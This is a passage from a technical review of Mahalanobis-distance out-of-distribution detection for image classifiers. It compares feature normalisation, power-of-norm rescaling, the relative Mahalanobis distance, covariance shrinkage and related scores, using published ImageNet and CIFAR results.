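$$\|z-\eta g\|^2=\|z\|^2+\eta^2\|g\|^2,$$

so every step makes the vector slightly longer. (Training actually changes the network's weights and not $z$ itself, so this only describes the tendency.) Haas and colleagues found that the images whose features changed most during training ended up with the longest vectors. They suggest that these images contain common features, which many training steps have adjusted, and that the length therefore measures familiarity.

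With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, normalising features during training and using their unnormalised length as the score raised the AUROC of a ResNet-18 from 77.8% to 97.4%. For a small vision transformer, the AUROC rose from 62.2% to 92.0%, although the FPR@95 was still 62.9%. On a harder near-OOD test, with a ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet and tested on CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 63.5% to 62.0% and classification accuracy fell from 46.5% to 39.9%.

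Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023) independently developed a similar method in *T2FNorm*. Their network classifies with normalised features, but for OOD detection it passes unnormalised features to the final layer and computes softmax confidence or another standard score, so the norm affects the score indirectly. In an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average norm was 6.16 for ID images and 5.43 for OOD images, a ratio of 1.13. With their training, the averages were 0.90 and 0.15, a ratio of about 6.

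When Regmi and colleagues normalised features only during training, the FPR@95 with softmax confidence fell from 53.4% to 19.7%. It rose to 48.7% when they also normalised the features for OOD scoring, so most of the improvement came from the feature length. Full normalisation at test time would therefore discard the most useful signal in a network trained this way. But they tested only small images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and warn that the results may not carry over to higher resolutions.

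### The norm in ordinary pretrained networks

Müller and Hein dispute that OOD images generally have smaller norms. The synthetic images they measured tended to have small norms, but NINCO photographs often had larger norms than ImageNet ones, whether or not the network was pretrained on a larger dataset. A score that rejects images with small norms would catch the synthetic images but miss many of the photographs. Müller and Hein conclude that norm-based scores may need special training, and point out that Park and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from simple networks trained for unusually long. Haas and colleagues raise the same objection, citing a ResNet-18 trained for 800 epochs.

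The two sides disagree less than it appears, because in Park and colleagues' own test without the count of active features, the plain norm was also nearly useless on ImageNet. Müller and Hein's explanation of SwinV2-B's poor detection is incomplete, however. They blame the large share of OOD images with fairly small norms, which is compatible with NINCO images having larger norms on average only if those norms vary widely, with many short vectors as well as many long ones. In that case, neither a lower nor an upper limit on the norm would separate the two sets well.

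The raw Mahalanobis distance also uses length in the opposite way from these scores. It rejects any vector that is long enough, and in networks like SwinV2-B it accepts very short ones. If OOD images always had shorter feature vectors, leaving the norm in the features would harm this detector, even though the norm itself would help identify OOD images.

A detector can avoid the conflict by computing a distance and then adjusting it using the norm. Park and colleagues divided other detectors' distances by their negative-aware norm, so that weakly activated images counted as farther away. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, this lowered the average FPR@95 of the nearest-neighbour score from 44.4% to 29.3%, and that of SSD, a detector based on Mahalanobis distances to clusters, from 42.9% to 27.5%. These gains come from a single contrastively trained ResNet, so they are weak evidence about pretrained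 transformers.

### Dividing by a power of the norm

Janiak and colleagues keep the length inside the distance but change how much it varies. They divide each feature vector by a power of its norm,

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta},$$

then compute the class means, shared covariance and distances from the transformed vectors. The direction stays the same, and a vector of length $r$ gets the new length $r^{1-\beta}$. The radial exponent $\beta$ can be any number, and they searched values from −2 to 2. For two vectors of length 4 and 16:

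| β | New length of the shorter vector | New length of the longer vector | Longer divided by shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16 | 256 | 16 |
| 0 (raw) | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 (full normalisation) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

Only the last column affects the detector, because a common scale cancels out of the Mahalanobis distance. Values of $\beta$ between 0 and 1 shrink the differences in length, and negative values increase them. Values above 1 reverse the order, so the vector that was originally four times as long as the other is a quarter as long at $\beta=2$.

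Janiak and colleagues' description obscures this reversal. They write that the map pushes lengths towards the unit sphere for $\beta>1$ and does the opposite for $\beta<1$, but $\beta=0.5$ brings a length of 16 closer to 1, and $\beta=2$ takes it past 1 to 0.0625. Elsewhere they describe values above 1 as "strong contraction", but contraction alone does not affect the scores. The relevant change is in the spread of the logarithm of the length, which the map multiplies by $|1-\beta|$, so at $\beta=2$ the lengths are as unequal as they were at the start.

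With $\beta>1$, this reversal makes very short feature vectors very long, so the detector rejects them, and moves very long ones towards the origin, where it may accept them. Park and colleagues also treat short vectors as more likely to be out-of-distribution. Setting $\beta$ below 1 still penalises long vectors, but less strongly than the raw distance does.

In the earlier two-class example, class B, with its mean at $(-30,0)$, is three times as large as class A, with its mean at $(10,0)$. The table gives the vertical part of the squared distance for one ordinary image and one OOD image near each class. Each ordinary image is two of its class's standard deviations from the class mean vertically, and each OOD image is four of the nearby class's standard deviations from that class's mean. The values are approximate because they use each class's spread at its average length.

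| β | Ordinary A (10, 2) | OOD near A (10, 4) | Ordinary B (−30, 6) | OOD near B (−30, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 28.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 22.3 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 13.8 | 3.8 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 21.4 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

At $\beta=0$, the OOD image near A has a smaller value than the ordinary B image. At $\beta=0.5$, it correctly has the larger value, but the margin is small. At $\beta=1$, the detector treats both classes alike. At $\beta=2$, the problem returns with the classes swapped, so the OOD image near B has a smaller value than the ordinary A image.

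Full normalisation is the best choice here because each class's spread is exactly proportional to the length of its features. If real classes with long features had only slightly wider spreads, a smaller $\beta$ would equalise them better. The right value depends on the network, and users have to choose it without knowing which OOD images they will encounter.

### Choosing β from in-distribution data

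Janiak and colleagues choose $\beta$ using two properties of the transformed ID features, measured on held-out ImageNet training images. The first is the local intrinsic dimensionality, $m$, which estimates how many directions the data fill in the neighbourhood of an image. If $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the distances from a feature vector to its $k$ nearest neighbours, the estimate is

$$m=-\Big[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\Big]^{-1},$$

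which they average over images, with $k=50$. In a space of many dimensions, most of the volume of a ball lies near its surface, so an image's neighbours are nearly all at the same distance. With just three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the formula gives 1.4. With distances 3, 3.5 and 4, it gives 7.1.

The second property, $s$, describes how unevenly the variance within classes is spread across directions. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to $\log\lambda_i$ against $i$, where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the shared covariance, sorted from largest to smallest. If $|s|=0.01$ in 768 dimensions, each eigenvalue on the fitted line is about 1% smaller than the one before, and the last is about 1/2,000 of the first. A larger $|s|$ means the variance is concentrated in fewer directions.

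Across networks with unmodified features, a lower product $m|s|$ was associated with better Mahalanobis detection. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between how many directions the data fill locally and how compact the classes need to be. But the product can't determine performance, because whitening the features makes all the eigenvalues equal, which brings $s$ and therefore the product to zero, yet leaves every raw Mahalanobis distance unchanged. At most, the product reflects some other difference between the networks.

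To choose $\beta$ for one network, they compute $P(\beta)=m(\beta)\,|s(\beta)|$ over a grid from −2 to 2. They average $P$ at the two ends and choose the interior point where $P$ differs most from that average. If $P$ takes the values 10, 14, 18, 15 and 12, the end average is 11, so they choose the point with 18, the maximum. If the values are 18, 12, 9, 13 and 16, the end average is 17, so they choose the point with 9, the minimum.

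The curve usually rises and then falls, so the rule usually picks its maximum. This seems to conflict with the finding that lower products are better across networks. Janiak and colleagues correctly reply that a correlation between networks need not determine the best setting within one, but this doesn't clearly justify choosing the maximum. The rule also doesn't check that the chosen point is a turning point, so on a steep straight line it would pick a point next to one of the ends. Their method has a fallback for curves without a clear turning point, but it applies only when the largest deviation from the average of the two ends is very small.

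### Size, stretch and the stability of ID scores

Janiak and colleagues try to explain the rule through their exact split of the squared distance into size (the squared length of the displacement from the class mean) and stretch (the weight that the inverse covariance gives to its direction). The stretch has a simple form. If $p_i$ is the share of the squared displacement that lies along eigenvector $i$, so that the shares add up to 1, then

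$$W=\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

Suppose the variance is 9 in one direction and 1 in another. A displacement with 90% of its squared length along the higher-variance direction has a stretch of $0.9/9+0.1/1=0.2$. If only 10% lies along that direction, the stretch is 0.91.

Besides rotating the displacements, the researchers changed other ingredients one at a time to check the formula:

- Moving every image's shares towards the average shares reduced the variation in stretch steadily to zero.
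- Changing the eigenvalues while keeping the shares fixed altered the variation in stretch substantially.
- Lengthening or shortening the displacements, with the covariance fixed, had no effect on stretch.

All these results follow from the definitions, so they confirm the calculation more than they test a theory. They imply that correcting for length alone can't remove all the instability, but they don't measure how much either source of variation harms OOD detection.

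Changing $\beta$ also affects more than size. It rescales the feature vector about the origin, which changes both the length and the direction of its displacement from the class mean. The covariance changes too, because the detector re-estimates it from the transformed features.

Janiak and colleagues defined instability as the variance of the log-distance over ID images, to connect $\beta$ with the two properties. As $\beta$ increased, instability rose in a ViT and fell in CLIP and BEiTv2, another vision transformer. This suggests why one exponent may not suit every network. They then approximated each network's instability curve by a weighted sum of $\log m$, $|s|$ and a measure of how far the eigenvalues deviate from the fitted line.

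The approximation is loose. Its median rank correlation with the true curve was about 0.54, even though the three weights were fitted to that curve separately for each network. The interquartile range was 0.67, and since a correlation can't exceed 1, at least a quarter of the networks had a correlation of 0.33 or less. The rule for choosing $\beta$ doesn't use the fitted weights, so its support comes mainly from the detection results.

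### Detection results with the chosen exponent

Janiak and colleagues' main comparison covers 12 networks, and their appendix extends it to 21. These are the average FPR@95 values over the five usual test sets, with some individual networks:

| Network | Raw (β = 0) | Full normalisation (β = 1) | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean of the 12 networks** | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| ViT-B/16 augreg | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
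| ViT-L/16 augreg | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned in two stages | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| EVA02-B, fine-tuned in two stages | 40.8% | 38.2% | 39.5% |
| **Mean of the 21 networks** | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| EVA02-B before fine-tuning | 53.4% | 44.6% | 40.6% |
| EVA02-L | 37.0% | 37.8% | 40.2% |

The chosen exponent beats both fixed settings on seven of the 12 networks. Its mean gain over full normalisation is 0.7 points, but more than 70% of that comes from the two augreg models. Full normalisation harms these models, and the chosen exponent only returns them to about their raw results. Without them, the mean gain is 0.2 points. Choosing the better of $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$ for each network with hindsight would give a mean of 35.5%, so most of the benefit comes from knowing when not to normalise.

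In the wider set of 21 networks, the gain over full normalisation shrinks to 0.4 points. All of this gain comes from the two augreg models and the EVA02-B that had not been fine-tuned. The other 18 networks do very slightly worse on average than with full normalisation. The rule fails most clearly on EVA02-L, where the exponent it chooses does 3.2 points worse than the raw distance and 2.4 points worse than full normalisation. On NINCO alone, the mean for the 21 networks falls from 46.5% with raw features to 45.0% with full normalisation and 44.5% with the chosen exponent. The gain is similarly small for the relative Mahalanobis distance, whose mean over the 12 networks falls from 36.1% with full normalisation to 35.8% with the chosen exponent.

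Differences this small are hard to interpret when two groups' results for the same network differ by much more. Janiak and colleagues report an accuracy of 78.5% and a raw FPR@95 of 35.7% for the augreg ViT-B/16, whereas Müller and Hein report 84.5% and 25.7%. Different image preprocessing might explain the gap. Comparing exponents within one study is still fair, but the best exponent for a network could change with the preprocessing.

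The rule has some value as a guide. On each of the five test sets, its results were generally closer to those of the best possible exponent than either fixed setting's were, with fewer large errors. But the best exponent for a given network varied with the OOD test set, and was sometimes negative or well above 1. Because the rule uses only ID data, it gives each network a single exponent, which can't be the best for every kind of OOD image.

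## Can a better covariance estimate or a reference distribution do the same work?

Some corrections leave the feature vectors unchanged and instead change the Gaussian model that the detector compares them with. The best known, the relative Mahalanobis distance, improves detection much less than normalisation does on average across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, but it greatly improves detection for some pretrained networks that normalisation hardly helps. Giving each class its own covariance makes detection far worse on ImageNet-1k, although it seems the most direct way to handle classes that differ in spread.

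### Subtracting a reference distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed the relative distance because the raw distance often missed near-OOD images. They fit one extra Gaussian to all the training features without using the labels, with mean $\hat\mu_0$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma_0$, and subtract the distance to it:

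$$D_{\text{rel}}(z)=\min_c\big[d_c(z)-d_0(z)\big],\qquad d_0(z)=(z-\hat\mu_0)^\top\hat\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_0).$$

A low value means that some class describes the image much better than the training set as a whole does. If $p_c$ is the Gaussian density of class $c$ and $p_0$ that of the background, then

$$\log\frac{p_c(z)}{p_0(z)}=-\tfrac12\big[d_c(z)-d_0(z)\big]+\tfrac12\log\frac{|\hat\Sigma_0|}{|\hat\Sigma|}.$$

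The last term is the same for every image and class, so ranking images by relative distance is the same as ranking them by their best likelihood ratio.

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, give the background Gaussian a more specific meaning. They model the features with a Dirichlet process mixture, which always reserves some probability for a class that has not appeared yet. The probability that an image comes from such a class is

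$$P(\text{new class}\mid z)=\frac{a\,p_{\text{new}}(z)}{a\,p_{\text{new}}(z)+\sum_c N_c\,p_c(z)},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$, $a$ sets how readily the model expects new classes, and $p_{\text{new}}$ averages over all the places where a new class might lie. With one covariance for all classes, many images per class and widely spread class means, the log-odds of a new class come close to half the relative distance plus a constant. So $p_0$ roughly describes where the images of an unseen class would fall, which is a better reason for using it than the name "background" suggests. On ImageNet-1k the two scores gave nearly the same AUROC, 79.3% and 80.0% on near-OOD images and 92.7% and 92.6% on far-OOD ones.

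### Which directions cancel

The covariance of all the features is exactly the shared covariance plus the covariance of the class means, $\hat\Sigma_0=\hat\Sigma+B$. Whiten the features with $\hat\Sigma$, then rotate them so that $B$ becomes diagonal, with entries $b_j$. Each $b_j$ says how widely the class means spread along direction $j$, in units of the variance within classes. If $x_j$, $m_{cj}$ and $m_{0j}$ are the new coordinates of the image, the class mean and the overall mean, then

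$$d_c(z)-d_0(z)=\sum_j\Big[(x_j-m_{cj})^2-\frac{(x_j-m_{0j})^2}{1+b_j}\Big].$$

Along a direction where all the class means are equal, $b_j=0$ and $m_{cj}=m_{0j}$, so the two parts cancel for any image. Where the class means are far apart, the second part is small and most of the raw distance remains. In between, the relative distance weights $x_j^2$ by $b_j/(1+b_j)$, which is 0.09 for $b_j=0.1$ and 0.9 for $b_j=9$.

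Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The OOD images had clearly larger distances only along the 120 directions with the most variance. ID and OOD images had similar distances along the other directions, but these still made up a large part of the total and obscured the difference along the first 120. Subtracting the background distance brought the contribution of those other directions close to zero and raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%.

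The formula explains why this works so well on CIFAR-100. A hundred class means can differ along at most 99 directions, and the network has 640 features, so at least 541 directions cancel exactly. No directions are guaranteed to cancel on ImageNet-1k, because 1,000 class means can differ along all 768 directions of a base-size vision transformer.

Cancelling can also remove the signal. In the earlier two-class example, the class means $(10,0)$ and $(-30,0)$ differ only horizontally, so the relative distance does not depend on the vertical coordinate. The two ordinary images, $(12,1)$ and $(-30,6)$, and the OOD image, $(10,4)$, all get a score of −0.95, whereas normalisation separated the OOD image from the other two.

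### Where the relative distance helps

Ren and colleagues reported their largest gain without pretraining on a benchmark of bacterial DNA sequences, where switching from the raw to the relative distance raised AUROC from 53.1% to 69.0%. Much of that gap arose because the raw distance got worse late in training. Its AUROC peaked at 66.2% after 50,000 steps and fell to 53.1% by step 500,000, although classification accuracy was still improving. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and then levelled off. This stability is useful because someone without OOD data can't tell when the raw distance is at its best, but the gain over that best is under three points.

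For vision transformers, whether the relative distance helped depended on fine-tuning. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, it raised the AUROC of a pretrained ViT-B/16 from 67.2% to 79.9%. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the raw distance reached 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes features that ID and OOD images share, which leaves little for the background Gaussian to correct.

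Janiak and colleagues found much the same with ImageNet-1k as ID data. For the augreg ViT-B/16 before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, the relative distance lowers the average FPR@95 over the five test sets from 53.2% to 39.8%. After fine-tuning, it raises the figure from 35.7% to 37.6%. These are some of their other base-size models:

| Network | Fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k? | Raw | Relative | Normalised | Relative, normalised |
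|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k | no | 56.5% | 36.7% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| EVA02, pretrained only | no | 53.4% | 44.0% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| BEiTv2, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k | no | 43.6% | 33.1% | 29.8% | 32.5% |
| DINOv2 | no | 33.8% | 41.4% | 34.5% | 41.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned in two stages | yes | 33.5% | 32.5% | 27.8% | 30.9% |

DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, is an exception to this pattern. It has had no fine-tuning, yet the relative distance makes its OOD detection nearly eight points worse. One guess is that OOD images stand out in DINOv2 along directions where the ImageNet-1k classes barely differ from one another, as in the two-class example.

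### A separate covariance for each class

Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class would account for differences in spread, but it is difficult with the amount of data available. In 1,024 dimensions, each matrix has $1024\cdot1025/2=524{,}800$ distinct entries, and no ImageNet-1k class has more than 1,300 training images.

Even with 1,300 images, the covariance estimate is poor in the directions that most affect the distance. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance will range from about 0.013 to 3.6. The detector divides squared displacements by these eigenvalues, so it inflates them nearly eightyfold along directions where the estimated variance is smallest only by chance. The training images of the class still average a squared distance of exactly 1,024 from their mean, because the matrix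 was fitted to them, but new images from the same class average about 4,900.

Müller and Hein test a Gaussian with a separate covariance for each class, fitted to normalised features. Its FPR@95 averages 56.3% over their 44 networks and five test sets, compared with 34.9% for a shared covariance on normalised features and 52.7% for plain softmax confidence. It does worse than the shared covariance on all 44 networks.

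Better estimates would leave another problem. With separate covariances, the log-density of class $c$ is

$$\log p_c(z)=-\tfrac12 d_c(z)-\tfrac12\log|\hat\Sigma_c|+\text{constant},$$

and the determinant no longer drops out. If one class is 10% wider than another in every one of 1,024 directions, its determinant term adds $2\cdot1024\cdot\log 1.1\approx195$ in units of squared distance. The squared distances of genuine members have a standard deviation of only about 45. A threshold on the density would therefore reject perfectly ordinary images of the wider class, while a threshold on $d_c$ alone would treat both classes alike. With a shared covariance, nobody has to choose between the two.

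### Between shared and separate

Shrinkage mixes a noisy estimate with a simpler, more stable one. For the covariance of a class, the natural target is the shared covariance:

$$\hat\Sigma_c^{\text{shrunk}}=(1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma_c+\rho\,\hat\Sigma,\qquad 0\le\rho\le1.$$

At $\rho=1$ this is the usual detector, and at $\rho=0$ each class uses only its own covariance. One can also shrink the shared covariance towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which replaces each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ by $(1-\rho)\lambda_j+\rho\bar\lambda$, where $\bar\lambda$ is their average. If the average is 1, then $\rho=0.1$ turns a variance of 0.01 into 0.109, and a displacement of 0.5 along that direction adds 2.3 to the squared distance instead of 25. Janiak and colleagues note that flattening the eigenvalues makes ID scores more stable. It also reduces the weight of the low-variance directions, and detection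 fails in some networks without them.

Linderman and colleagues let the data choose the amount of shrinkage. They first checked that the covariances really differ, using a DeiT ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 features, of which they kept the 128 leading principal components. For every pair of ImageNet-1k classes they computed

$$\Big[\sum_i\big(\log\lambda_i(\hat\Sigma_1^{-1}\hat\Sigma_2)\big)^2\Big]^{1/2},$$

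where the $\lambda_i$ are eigenvalues. This is zero if the two matrices are equal. The values were consistently larger than for simulated classes with a common covariance and the same sampling error. The differences also had a simple form, since a class with more variance than average in one direction tended to have more in nearly all of them. The deviation score suggested the same for SwinV2-B, where most of the mismatch seemed to lie in the overall size of each class's cloud.

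Their hierarchical model treats the class covariances as draws from one common distribution, an inverse Wishart centred on the shared covariance, with a parameter $\nu_0$ that controls how closely the draws cluster. In $d$ dimensions, and leaving out a small term from the uncertainty about the class means, the expected covariance of a class given its images is the shrinkage formula with

$$\rho_c=\frac{\nu_0-d-1}{\nu_0-d-1+N_c}.$$

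The fewer images a class has, the more its covariance estimate depends on the shared covariance rather than its own. With a large $\nu_0$, the method reduces to the usual detector. An iterative algorithm estimates $\nu_0$ from the training features in about ten rounds, so the method requires no OOD images.

They also tried two models with far fewer parameters. The diagonal model rotates the features so that the shared covariance is diagonal, then estimates only one variance per class and direction. For ImageNet-1k, this means estimating 768,000 numbers instead of 295 million. The coupled model adds a scale factor $\gamma_c$ for each class. This centres the prior variance of class $c$ along direction $j$ near $\gamma_c\,\sigma_j^2$ and lets a class be wider or narrower in all directions at once.

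| Model on ImageNet-1k | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | 79.0% | 92.6% |
| Relative distance | 80.0% | 92.6% |
| Full covariances, hierarchical | 70.7% | 86.3% |
| Diagonal, hierarchical | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| Coupled diagonal, hierarchical | 81.0% | 90.7% |

Even with learned shrinkage, full covariances overfit badly, and detection stopped improving once the features had more than 128 dimensions. Linderman and colleagues suspect that a single shrinkage parameter $\nu_0$ is too crude for a matrix this large because it shrinks well-estimated and badly estimated directions equally. On CIFAR-10, which has thousands of images per class and only 512 features, full covariances gave the best results of any model they tried. The coupled model gains one point over the relative distance on near-OOD images but loses almost two on far-OOD ones, which does not justify its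 added complexity.

The scale factor is still the most interesting part, because it addresses the same mismatch as normalisation but adjusts the covariance instead of the features. In the two-class example, the shared variances are 20 and 5, and factors of 0.2 for class A and 1.8 for class B recover both true covariances exactly. Normalisation rescales each image's features separately, so it can also handle variation in norm within a class, which a per-class factor cannot. Linderman and colleagues did not normalise their features. Fitting their model to normalised features would show how much variation between classes is left for the scale factors to explain.

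### Using part of the spectrum

If some directions carry the signal and others add noise, a detector could simply leave the noisy ones out. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, defined a partial Mahalanobis distance that sums over a chosen range of eigenvectors, from the $i$-th to the $k$-th:

$$d_c^{(i,k)}(z)=\sum_{j=i}^{k}\frac{\big(u_j^\top(z-\hat\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

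Earlier researchers concluded that the low-variance directions contain information critical for detecting OOD images, even if it is of little use for classification. Ren and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100 these directions only added noise. They point out that the earlier work dealt mainly with far-OOD images, and that using the partial distance requires choosing a range of directions.

The useful range of directions also changes from network to network, so the type of test image can't be the whole explanation. Janiak and colleagues found this by computing FPR@95 from the first $K$ directions alone and then from the last $K$ alone.

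They also measured the separation along each direction, which is its average contribution to the squared distance for OOD images minus its average contribution for ID images. A BEiTv2 model fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k had larger separations along many directions than one fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, but it detected OOD images no better. These averages don't measure how much scores vary between individual images. If 768 Gaussian features were independent, the squared distance would have a standard deviation of about 39. If a common factor, such as the norm, also makes the whole squared distance vary by 10% from image to image, that factor alone contributes a standard deviation of about 77, and dropping directions doesn't remove it because it affects them all.

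ViM uses the low-variance directions in another way. It takes the main directions of the training features around its own origin $u$, and measures the length $r(z)$ of the part of $z-u$ that lies outside them. It then treats this residual, times a constant $k$, as the logit of an imaginary OOD class:

$$\text{score}(z)=\frac{e^{k\,r(z)}}{e^{k\,r(z)}+\sum_c e^{\ell_c(z)}}.$$

The residual is an ordinary length, with no division by the variances, and it ignores the class means. ViM also has some protection against variation in length, because if the logits are zero at $u$, moving a vector away from $u$ scales the residual and the logits by the same factor. In Müller and Hein's results for SwinV2-B, ViM has an average FPR@95 of 35.7%, compared with 41.6% for the raw distance and 26.7% for the normalised distance. But over all 44 networks, ViM averages 41.9%, hardly better than the raw distance's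 42.5%.

### Using the distances to all classes

The detectors above that compute a distance to every class keep only the best match. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, noticed that the other distances are informative too. An ID image tends to lie close to one class mean and about equally far from the rest, while an OOD image has a less distinct nearest class. They start from normalised features and add the variance of the distances across classes to the familiarity score:

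$$S(z)=-\min_c d_c(\tilde z)+w\,\operatorname{Var}_c\big[d_c(\tilde z)\big].$$

If the nearest of 1,000 classes is at a squared distance of 700 and all the others are at 1,500, the variance of the squared distances is about 640. If the nearest is at 1,100 instead, the variance is about 160.

The method's theoretical argument assumes neural collapse, with class means that are all equally far apart. A thousand equidistant points need at least 999 dimensions. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and Swin-B has 1,024, but ViT-B has only 768. The AUROC gains over the normalised distance roughly follow that order, with 1.19 points for ResNet-50, 1.20 for Swin-B and 0.30 for ViT-B. Three networks are too few to confirm that feature dimension explains the difference, but ViT-B clearly benefits least.

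The averages over the three networks and the five test sets also show how far the variance term can stand in for normalisation:

| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | 80.2% | 62.9% |
| Raw distance plus variance | 86.8% | 52.3% |
| Normalised distance | 87.8% | 47.4% |
| Normalised distance plus variance | 88.6% | 44.7% |
| Variance alone | 59.9% | 88.9% |

On raw features, the variance term provides most of normalisation's improvement in AUROC and about two thirds of its improvement in FPR@95. A likely reason is that it offsets part of the raw distance's dependence on feature length, which may account for much of its benefit. Lengthening a feature vector increases the term $z^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}z$ in the squared distance, which makes the image look less familiar. This term is the same for every class, so it drops out of the variance. Lengthening the vector also makes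 the term $-2z^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c$ vary more across classes, which makes the image look more familiar. Shortening the vector reverses both effects.

MahaVar needs a weight $w$, which Kim and Yoon chose using validation images from OpenImages-O, one of the five test collections. The normalised distance has nothing to tune, so the comparison somewhat favours MahaVar. This seems not to matter much on ResNet-50, since a ratio-based version that needs no weight did about as well as the tuned one.

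### Norm variation or another fault?

If the relative distance and normalisation fully repaired the same fault, then applying one after the other would change nothing. These are the average FPR@95 values for the four combinations in the two main studies:

| Study and test data | Raw | Relative | Normalised | Relative, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Hein, 44 networks, five sets | 42.5% | 41.8% | 34.9% | 38.9% |
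| Müller and Hein, 44 networks, NINCO | 53.8% | 49.2% | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| Janiak and colleagues, 21 networks, five sets | 40.4% | 38.3% | 37.6% | 37.5% |
| Janiak and colleagues, 21 networks, NINCO | 46.5% | 42.8% | 45.0% | 42.1% |

In the first row, normalising improves the raw distance by 7.6 points and the relative distance by only 2.9. The algebra implies that the two corrections partly overlap, because the relative distance shrinks the weight of $x_j^2$ and so reduces the effect of length without removing it. Normalisation still improves the relative distance on 39 of the 44 networks, so a good deal of norm variation still affects it.

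Once the features have unit length, subtracting the background distance lowers performance by four points on average. Nearly half of that drop comes from four ResNets on which the normalised relative distance does very badly, but the other 40 networks still lose about two points. The drop probably occurs because the relative distance discounts directions that normalisation has made more reliable, and so loses useful evidence.

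The relative distance does better in Janiak and colleagues' averages, and on NINCO it beats normalisation. The choice of networks explains only part of the disagreement. Müller and Hein find that normalising lowers the FPR@95 on NINCO by 13.7 points for a DeiT3-B with 384-pixel images, while Janiak and colleagues find a drop of 2.5 points for what is almost certainly the same checkpoint. Janiak and colleagues also report a lower accuracy for it (83.8% against 86.7%), as they do for the augreg ViT-B/16, so different preprocessing may again be part of the reason.

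The results for individual networks are clearer than the averages. For SwinV2-B, the relative distance lowers the average FPR@95 from 41.6% to 36.9%, and normalisation lowers it to 26.7%. For the EVA02 model fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, normalisation lowers it only from 56.5% to 50.6%, while the relative distance lowers it to 36.7%. Combining the two is a point worse than using the relative distance alone. Unequal norms therefore can't be the main problem with that network. Its features probably vary a great deal in ways unrelated to the 1,000 classes, and dividing by the norm removes none of that variation.

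## On which architectures and test sets do the corrections help?

Dividing features by their norm improves the Mahalanobis distance on most ImageNet classifiers, whatever their architecture. It lowers the average FPR@95 on 41 of the 44 checkpoints that Müller and Hein tested, and on 17 of the 21 that Janiak and colleagues tested. Both groups find that it worsens detection on the base-size and large augreg ViTs. The average benefit is 7.6 points in the larger study and 2.8 in the smaller one, and a little more than half of that difference comes from the choice of networks.

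### The 44 checkpoints

Müller and Hein took 44 public checkpoints, with accuracies from 75.5% to 90.1%, and computed 16 OOD scores for each on the five usual test sets. Normalising the features lowered the mean FPR@95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 42.5% to 34.9% and raised its mean AUROC from 89.1% to 91.2%. On 30 of the 44 networks, the normalised distance had the lowest average FPR@95 of all 16 scores. Averaging the results by family gives this:

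| Family | Networks | FPR@95, raw | FPR@95, normalised | Change in single networks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT | 10 | 40.1% | 35.2% | −16.7 to +2.9 |
| DeiT3 | 6 | 45.7% | 39.7% | −7.8 to −4.8 |
| EVA02 | 4 | 33.2% | 30.6% | −4.5 to −1.2 |
| CLIP and SigLIP | 4 | 31.8% | 24.3% | −15.1 to −4.3 |
| SwinV2 | 4 | 45.9% | 32.6% | −17.1 to −7.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 8 | 39.6% | 31.9% | −11.0 to −3.9 |
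| EfficientNetV2 | 3 | 44.9% | 37.3% | −8.9 to −6.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 1 | 63.3% | 52.5% | −10.8 |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 3 | 46.6% | 44.6% | −6.1 to +2.5 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 1 | 95.5% | 44.5% | −51.0 |

(SigLIP is a close relative of CLIP with a different training loss, and MLP-Mixer is a patch-based network without attention.)

The contrastively trained ResNet-50 in the last row distorts the overall means. Without it, the mean improvement falls to 6.5 points in FPR@95 and from 2.1 points to 1.3 in AUROC. The median improvement in FPR@95, just under 6 points, is probably the fairest single figure. On that ResNet, ASH, which prunes weak activations before computing the logits, does better than the normalised Mahalanobis distance, with an FPR@95 of 40.6%.

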